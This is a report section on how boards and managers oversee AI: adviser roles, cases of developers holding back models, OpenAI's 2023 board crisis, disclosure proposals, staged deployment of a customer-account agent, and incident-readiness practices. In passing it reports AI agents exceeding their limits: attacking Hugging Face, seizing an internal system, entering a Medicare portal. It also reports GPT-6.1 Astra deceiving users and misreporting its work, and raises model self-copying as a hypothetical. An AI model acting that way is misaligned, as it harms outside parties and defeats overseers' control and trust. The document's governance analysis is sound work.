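The other remedy is to hire advisers. A board can choose a specialist in biology for one model and one in cybersecurity for the next, and replace either if a conflict of interest arises. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports that 42% of respondents to the Conference Board's survey said their boards were learning about AI from external advisers, compared with 67% for discussion at regular meetings.

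Much of what directors learn still comes from the executives they oversee. Marks and colleagues report that 72% of Deloitte's respondents said their boards talked about AI with the chief information or technology officer, while only 12% named the chief risk officer. A technology chief may explain a system well but leave out the best argument against launching it.

Advisers have weaknesses too. They have no vote, see only what the company shows them, and may soften a conclusion if they hope for more work. An adviser hired to give one talk a year is also little help when the board has to judge a particular model.

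The two remedies, expert directors and an adviser, work better together. An expert director can tell whether the adviser has answered the question, and the adviser can spend several days on work that a part-time director doesn't have time to do. An AI developer could reasonably have two expert directors and an adviser whom the committee chooses. An airline or a bank with a few important AI systems probably needs only the adviser and one director who is comfortable with data.

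### Who has held back a model

Competent directors must also be willing to say no. In PwC's *Board underperformance is at a breaking point* (2025), 55% of directors said at least one colleague should be replaced. PwC named collegiality and discomfort with hard conversations as barriers. A director who can't ask a colleague to leave may find it even harder to tell the chief executive to cancel a launch.

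Many boards may also want to adopt AI faster. In Deloitte's survey, 53% of directors and executives felt their organisation needed to speed up adoption. At a company like the airline, the pressure to launch could come from the board itself.

AI developers have nevertheless held back models several times. The table lists the best-known cases.

| When | What the company did | Who announced or explained it | Reason or evidence given | Outside pressure to hold back | Role of the board |
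|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, and released it in stages by November | OpenAI | Fear that people would use it for fake news and spam | None obvious | Undisclosed |
| Mid-2022 | Anthropic finished its first Claude model but did not release it until March 2023 | Anthropic's leaders, afterwards | More safety testing, and a wish not to speed up a race | None obvious | Undisclosed |
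| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, and released it in August | Sam Altman | Safety tests were unfinished, and OpenAI could not take the model back once people had it | None obvious | Undisclosed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | None obvious beforehand | Undisclosed |
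| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and research involving Astra and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold | OpenAI | Astra might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks | Strong, after the attack on Hugging Face | A committee was overseeing a review of the attack. Its role in the pause is undisclosed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The model failed tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions | Strong, after several incidents | Undisclosed |
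| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks | Dario Amodei | More time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it | A public debate about slowing down, in which Amodei was a leading voice | Undisclosed |

There is no public sign that a board or committee made any of these seven decisions. The directors may still have privately asked for a delay, or approved one that management proposed. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

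The public record is also incomplete. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Without that report, the decision might have stayed secret. Companies may have dropped other models without anyone outside knowing.

### What the two Astra decisions reveal about management

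GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of managers stopping a release themselves. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October launch shortly before its developer conference, when a company usually wants something new to announce. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Jain said it had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

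The timing makes it hard to know how much of this was voluntary. One of OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, and others had attacked Hugging Face in July. Another incident involving a model that exceeded its instructions would have been very damaging.

The failures would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. A customer who asks a model to fix some software doesn't want it to change other files and then misreport what it did. Cancelling the model therefore partly served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as safety. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will drop a model that customers might not trust, but weaker evidence that they would drop one that customers love and that endangers other people.

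The August decision is closer to that harder case, because a model that is good at hacking can also be very good at ordinary programming. Axios reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to release, along with a significant number of research projects, which had to meet a tougher security standard before restarting. OpenAI denied that its new safety measures were simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

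OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within days of confirming that the model had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had been strengthening its monitoring and safeguards by then, and it may have been right that these were enough. But the Safety and Security Committee exists for decisions like this. Knowing what the committee asked before that release would be more useful than knowing its role in all the other cases.

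Anthropic's delay was more clearly voluntary, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. It also had a commercial cost, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Amodei announced it in an essay urging Congress to regulate AI, and the delay made that argument more persuasive. As chief executive, he could also have chosen not to wait the six weeks, so the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors could do if they disagreed with him.

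### The five days in November 2023

The best-known test of a board's power at an AI developer went badly for the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit directors had almost complete legal control of the company. Shareholders could not vote them out, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

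The directors soon found that they needed the cooperation of people they had no power over. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. By Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and investors might have withdrawn if Altman did not return.

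Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced that Altman would return. The directors still had the legal right to refuse, but refusing might have left them in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

Critics of board oversight probably go too far when they conclude that a board can't remove a chief executive whom staff and investors support. OpenAI's directors never gave the staff a detailed explanation for removing Sam Altman, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. Helen Toner later said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. The secrecy also left them without a permanent successor or the support of any major investor.

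Dismissing a chief executive is also a much bigger step than delaying a model. A two-month delay costs the company some revenue, but staff keep their jobs and their shares probably keep most of their value. Engineers who would resign over the loss of a leader might accept a delay if the safety team could show them the failed test. We can't infer from the events of 2023 how OpenAI's staff would have reacted to such a delay, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

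Still, a chief executive could escalate a small dispute by threatening to resign if the board delays a launch. The directors would then face the same choice as in 2023. To make its power to delay believable, a board therefore needs a successor who could take over the next day and written reasons it can show staff and investors. It should also tell both groups in advance which limits would lead it to stop a model. At companies where a founder controls the votes, none of this would be enough if the founder wanted to launch.

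### Why boards rarely seem to stop anything

If boards rarely stop releases, the reason may be that managers deal with the danger first, or that directors are unable or unwilling to act. The public record would look the same in either case.

| Over two years | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that management planned | 20 | 20 |
| Releases that the safety team or an outside evaluator opposed | 6 | 6 |
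| Of those, releases that management fixed or cancelled before the board's decision | 6 | 1 |
| Releases that reached the board with the objection unresolved | 0 | 5 |
| Releases that the board stopped | 0 | 0 |

Neither board had ever stopped a release. Developer A's directors had no reason to, while Developer B's approved five launches despite serious objections.

Developer A's board may even be the more powerful of the two, because managers who expect directors to reject a weak safety case have good reason to fix the model before the meeting. But they might also be careful people who would have fixed it without a board. Only the order of events could help tell these explanations apart, for example if management cancelled a launch the day after the committee sent its questions.

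The known cases support the first explanation, because managers at OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly held models back, most visibly when the model was unreliable, the company was already under scrutiny, or the delay was short. The second explanation rests mainly on one unusual week in 2023 and on the founders' control of votes at some other companies. Nobody has yet produced a public example of directors at a leading AI developer stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted, so it would be unwise to treat the board's power as a proven safeguard.

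### What companies could disclose

A developer could settle much of this with one page a year. It would give the number of:

- major releases, and how many of them the board or its committee reviewed before launch
- releases that the safety team opposed, and releases that an outside evaluator opposed
- releases that management delayed, changed or cancelled, before and after the committee first asked about them
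- releases that the committee delayed, refused or allowed only with extra safeguards
- times that the chief executive or the full board overruled the committee

The company should count the evaluators' objections separately from the safety team's, because staff who are afraid to speak up might record none. If evaluators opposed six releases and the safety team opposed none, directors would have a reason to find out why.

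Annual totals of refusals would reveal little about any one model, and a company worried about exposing secrets or alarming investors could publish them six months late. A more serious concern is that managers might press the committee to make its requests informally, so that they are left out of the totals. An internal auditor could check the totals against the committee's emails and minutes.

Few companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. Among the large companies EY examined, 16% gave some information about how managers report to the board on AI.

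Cybersecurity disclosure used to be patchy too. In 2019, 57% of the companies in EY's study explained how managers reported to the board on cybersecurity. By 2025 all of them did, after the US Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2023 to require public companies to describe how they oversee it. A similar rule for AI could take years and would not cover developers without public investors. But California's attorney general could ask OpenAI for its numbers at their next quarterly meeting.

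## Whether accountability can be built while the system is already in use

Most companies started using AI before they had owners, auditors or a board committee for it. Even the six developers that signed the Accord gave themselves until the end of 2026 to appoint outside auditors, long after people had begun using their models. Some specialists think no system should run until somebody is accountable for it and can stop it. Others think rules written before anyone uses a system are mostly guesses, so companies should write them as they learn.

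### How far oversight lags behind use

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) surveyed 950 senior business leaders in the United States in February and March 2026. About three in four said their board had approved major AI investments, but 48% said it had set no expectations for governing AI. Nearly three in four organisations were giving AI agents access to their data and processes, while only 20% had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure. Together, these figures imply that at least about half of the organisations were giving agents access without a tested plan.

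Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* looks at three basic board tasks: taking part in AI briefings or education, setting expectations for AI policies or governance, and making AI part of regular oversight. Only 11% of leaders surveyed said their board had done all three. Their organisations were twice as likely as the full sample to have fully integrated AI into their operations (28% against 14%), which Grant Thornton treats as a sign that good oversight speeds up adoption. But the same percentages imply that nearly four in five organisations with fully integrated AI had boards that had not done all three.

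The link between oversight and adoption is only a correlation. A board may ask for briefings because the company already depends on AI. Grant Thornton surveyed different organisations at one point in time, so it can't know that those still testing AI will end up like the leaders, though it calls them "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". In CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*, one of the firm's partners says more carefully that governance is "correlated with" better results. Most respondents worked in operations, finance or IT, and may know little about what their directors discuss. Grant Thornton also sells advice on AI governance, and it acknowledges that its page on boards supports its marketing.

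BSI's July 2026 collection has similar findings. In BSI's own 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 24% reported having an AI governance programme and 30% a process for assessing AI risks. BSI also cites a March 2026 survey of 662 IT leaders and 249 other business users by the research firm Foundry, in which 53% of organisations had a formal process for approving AI. Like Grant Thornton, BSI sells related services.

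BSI reports that 28% of organisations conduct AI impact assessments, but the true share may be higher. The figure comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which found that 72% of 2,972 companies did not report conducting one. The data come from public disclosures and companies' survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, and a company may assess its systems without reporting it. The same caution applies to the finding that only 12% have a policy on human oversight.

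These sources are good evidence that many companies use AI before they have finished organising its oversight. They don't show whether those companies have more accidents, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Why some want the structure first

The strongest reason to build accountability first is that a system is easiest to stop before launch. The company then loses only some time and expected savings. A year after launch, the company may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and an owner who wants to switch the system off has to explain who will do that work instead.

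A system can also cause harm on its first day. An agent that can open a million customer accounts could repeat one mistake thousands of times before managers agree on who should fix it. The company can't recover records it never kept, so if logging was off, nobody can work out later which customers the agent harmed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports this view on the basic structure. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its framework for managing AI risks, allows companies to do most of the work in any order, "assuming a governance structure is in place". NIST also wants companies to test systems before deploying them. The EU will require deployers of many high-risk systems to assign trained overseers with real authority, but not until December 2027 at the earliest.

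### Why others want rules to grow with use

The case for waiting until a system is in use to write the rules is that companies learn a lot from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by NIST, points out that most tests before launch take place in controlled conditions, which can't reproduce everything that real users do. A model can also respond differently to the same input. A company that bases all its rules on such tests may therefore prepare for the wrong problems. For example, a bank could spend three months on rules to stop an agent being rude, then find that the bigger problem is customers persuading it to give them access to a relative's account.

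Heavy rules also have drawbacks. A trial with twenty users doesn't need its own committee, and if approval takes six months, staff may turn to tools that nobody has approved or even knows about. BSI observes that companies still testing AI tend to oversee it informally while the risks are relatively contained.

But a company learns very little from even a year of using a system unless somebody is responsible for reading the logs. Rao and colleagues include who should monitor a system in their list of open questions.

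The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. A company can't predict every danger, so it will have to set some limits after a trial. But it can decide in advance who answers for the system, who can stop it, what to record and how a serious problem reaches the board, because none of that depends on which dangers appear. The company should settle those duties before launch and can write the detailed rules later.

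### Staged deployment

A company can build accountability while an AI system is already in use by deploying it in stages. The system gets more freedom at each stage, and each stage requires certain people and evidence to be in place.

| Stage | Duty that somebody must already hold | Evidence that unlocks the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A manager keeps the list of all AI systems | An entry showing what the system does, what data it can reach, what it can change and who supplies it |
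| Named owner | An executive appoints the owner and gives them power to refuse or stop the system | A tested off switch, working logs, and written limits that would end the pilot |
| Limited pilot | Staff check the system's actions, and somebody on call can stop it | Results for each group of users, and a response to every unexpected problem |
| Monitoring | An analyst reads the alerts, and somebody outside the project tests them | The alerts catch an agreed share of planted errors, and staff have practised a shutdown |
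| Wider release | A risk manager who does not work for the owner approves each increase, and a board committee knows the limits | Errors stay within the limits at each size, and the company can cope if the system is off |
| Periodic re-approval | The owner has to apply again, and internal auditors check the evidence | New test results. Without them, the system loses its access |

Monitoring starts on the first day of the pilot. It also needs its own stage, because a pilot in which staff check every action can't show whether the alerts would catch a mistake once those checks stop.

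NIST asks for most of these pieces, including an inventory, documented roles, an early decision on whether to go ahead, and regular tests during use. It does not say how often a company should reapprove a system. NIST (2026) lists as open questions how often to monitor systems and how monitoring relates to auditing. Reapproval every six months is a reasonable starting point for an agent that can change customers' accounts, but no study has shown that this is better than every three or twelve months.

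The main practical danger is that a pilot never ends. A manager who expects a difficult approval can keep calling a system a pilot while its users grow from 200 to 20,000. Every pilot should therefore have an end date and a maximum number of users, and the system should lose its access when it reaches either limit.

### An agent with access to customer accounts

A hypothetical broadband company has a million customers, who make about 10,000 account requests a day. It wants an AI agent to read accounts, change contact details and issue credits of up to £20.

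While filling in the inventory, the IT manager finds that the agent would use a login that can open every account and see bank details. The company replaces that login with one that opens only the current customer's account and hides the bank details. This removes a large risk before any testing.

The chief operating officer appoints the head of customer service as the owner. The owner names deputies for nights and weekends, and one of them tests the off switch. The switch stops new conversations but lets the agent finish changes it has already started, so engineers fix this before the pilot begins.

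The pilot covers 10,000 customers, who make about 100 requests a day. The agent proposes each change and a member of staff approves or rejects it. After 30 days, staff have rejected 90 of 3,000 proposals, and 30 of those came from people trying to get into the account of a relative or former partner. The company had no rule for this, so it now requires a code sent to the customer's existing phone before the agent can open an account or change contact details. Supporters of learning from use have this kind of lesson in mind, and nobody was harmed because staff were checking the proposals.

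In the monitoring stage, the agent acts by itself for the same 10,000 customers. Testers use dummy accounts to make 40 improper requests that the agent has been set up to accept. The company had decided that the alerts must catch at least 36, but they catch 29. The owner keeps the pilot at the same size for another month while engineers improve the alerts, which then catch 38.

During that second month, the agent handles 3,000 real requests without giving anyone access to the wrong account. This isn't enough evidence for a full launch. If the agent made this mistake in one of every 1,000 requests on average, the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 requests. At that rate, with 10,000 requests a day, about ten customers would lose control of their accounts each day.

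The risk manager therefore approves a release to 10% of customers. After 30 days, there have been 30,000 requests without a case, so by the same reasoning the rate is at most about one in 10,000, or one customer a day at full scale. The owner and the risk manager take that figure to the board's risk committee, which must decide whether it is acceptable and how quickly the company must correct such an error.

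The committee should also ask what would happen if the agent had to stop. Before the project, 200 employees each handled 50 requests a day. If the company keeps only 40 of them, a shutdown would leave 8,000 requests a day unanswered. The owner will hesitate to order one, and more so as more staff leave. The company could reduce this problem by keeping more staff, or by adding a setting in which the agent answers questions but can't change anything.

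The approval lasts six months, but some changes should reopen it sooner.

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | What the company repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new version may respond differently to the same request | The planted requests, then a week with 1% of customers and staff approving each change |
| New permissions, such as credits of up to £200 | A single mistake can do more damage, and the agent attracts more fraud | The pilot, for the new action only |
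| New users, such as business customers | They ask for different things, and one account may have many people on it | The pilot and the monitoring stage, for the new group |
| New owner | The new owner has not accepted the risks or practised a shutdown | The owner's review of the evidence, and a shutdown drill |

Small changes, such as fixing a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, don't need a full review. The owner only has to record them. But the owner shouldn't be the only person who decides which changes are small, because they are under pressure to keep the system running. The risk manager could check a sample of the changes each month.

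### What the two main frameworks ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) covers similar ground. It is voluntary and under revision.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and makes sure the system of management works | Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI |
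| Roles | Top management assigns responsibility and authority, including for reporting to it on performance | Roles and lines of communication are written down and clear to everyone involved |
| Going ahead | Designated managers approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains | The company decides whether development or deployment should proceed |
| Timing | The order of the requirements does not imply an order for carrying them out | The governance structure comes first. The company tests before deployment and regularly afterwards |

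A company can use much of the same paperwork for the NIST framework and the ISO standard, because NIST has matched its framework to a final draft of the standard. According to Aviso Consultancy, the standard's controls also include a process for reporting concerns throughout a system's life. This could let staff like the airline's engineer raise concerns without going through their manager.

The ISO standard's clause on roles requires reports only to "top management", which the standard defines separately from the board, or "governing body". A company could therefore meet that clause without its directors seeing a single report. If the company applies the standard to only one part of the business, top management means the people who run that part. If the broadband company applied it to customer service alone, the reports would go to the head of customer service, who already owns the agent.

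A company can pay an independent body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes this as independent verification of how the management system performs, though DNV sells such certificates. Certification has some value because somebody from outside has looked for assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits, which many companies in the surveys lacked.

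But the certificate covers the company's management, not its models. Aguardic, a vendor in this market, points out that a certified company's model can still leak data or produce harmful answers, and that the certificate may not cover the product a customer wants to buy. Some auditors accept written procedures where others expect technical controls. Certification doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act either. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices, while the Act focuses on individual systems and product safety.

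A buyer should therefore ask for two documents with the certificate. The scope shows which parts of the supplier's business the certificate covers. The "statement of applicability" lists the controls the supplier uses and its reasons for leaving any out. If the broadband company's supplier had left out the control on event logs, the broadband company would want to know before giving the agent access to customers.

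### AI inside bought software

Staged deployment depends on a company knowing when it is launching an AI system. Companies often don't know, because suppliers add AI to software they already use. For example, a recruitment team could find that its old database now ranks applicants, so the system is in use before anyone has approved it.

Many companies seem too confident that they can govern AI in tools they did not build. In Schellman's survey, 69% said they were confident they could, but only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks of other companies' AI. Schellman also notes that suppliers rarely disclose what AI their tools contain or how it handles data, and it is hard to see how a company could govern a feature it doesn't know about.

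According to Aviso Consultancy, a control in the ISO standard requires the organisation to make sure that responsibility throughout the AI system's life is divided between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. NIST also calls for a backup plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails. In practice, the buyer needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of new AI features and model versions, leave new features off until the buyer turns them on, and share logs after an incident.

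A small company may be unable to negotiate such terms with a very large software supplier. It can still turn features off, limit the data the software can reach, and name an employee to read the supplier's update notices. If none of that is possible and the software makes important decisions about people, the company should consider a different supplier.

A company that discovers AI already running has to build accountability while the AI is in use. It should start with the systems that could do the most harm. For each one, it can name an owner within days, stop the system gaining new permissions or users, and turn off any function that nobody can monitor. The owner then runs the pilot that was missed on the live system, for example by having staff recheck 200 of its recent decisions. NIST's framework allows for this, since it includes re-evaluating the business case for AI systems a company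 already has. If the owner can't gather the evidence by an agreed date, the system should go back to the pilot stage.

### Systems that only a developer's staff use

For AI developers, waiting until release to build accountability is too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's staff heavily used Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. Unreleased systems may have thousands of users inside the company, or none, and still be able to reach outside computers.

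In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice for developers in this position, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

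The agencies want most of the controls in place before anything goes wrong. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it clearly what is out of bounds, and limit its internet use to an approved list where possible. They should build a way to stop it quickly, decide in advance how to rate an incident's severity, and run drills. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses.

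The agencies' definition of an incident is useful for boards because it does not require harm to an outsider. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the limits its operator set. Developers should also have criteria for near-misses, in which an incident could easily have happened. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. This takeover would very probably have counted as an incident, although no other company had yet been harmed.

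The agencies also advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI had restarted its tests only two days after that discovery. A developer could require the owner of a test to show someone outside the research team that the gap is closed before restarting the test, and to tell the board committee if that person disagrees.

The argument for learning from use is weakest here. The broadband company could let its agent make small mistakes because staff were checking each change and could reverse it. A developer can't reverse a break-in at another company, or recover a model that has copied itself onto someone else's computers. The developer can still start with a short test of a weaker version of the model, without internet access, and relax each of these limits as the evidence improves. But the test needs an owner, and someone on duty with the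 power to stop it, before the model first runs.
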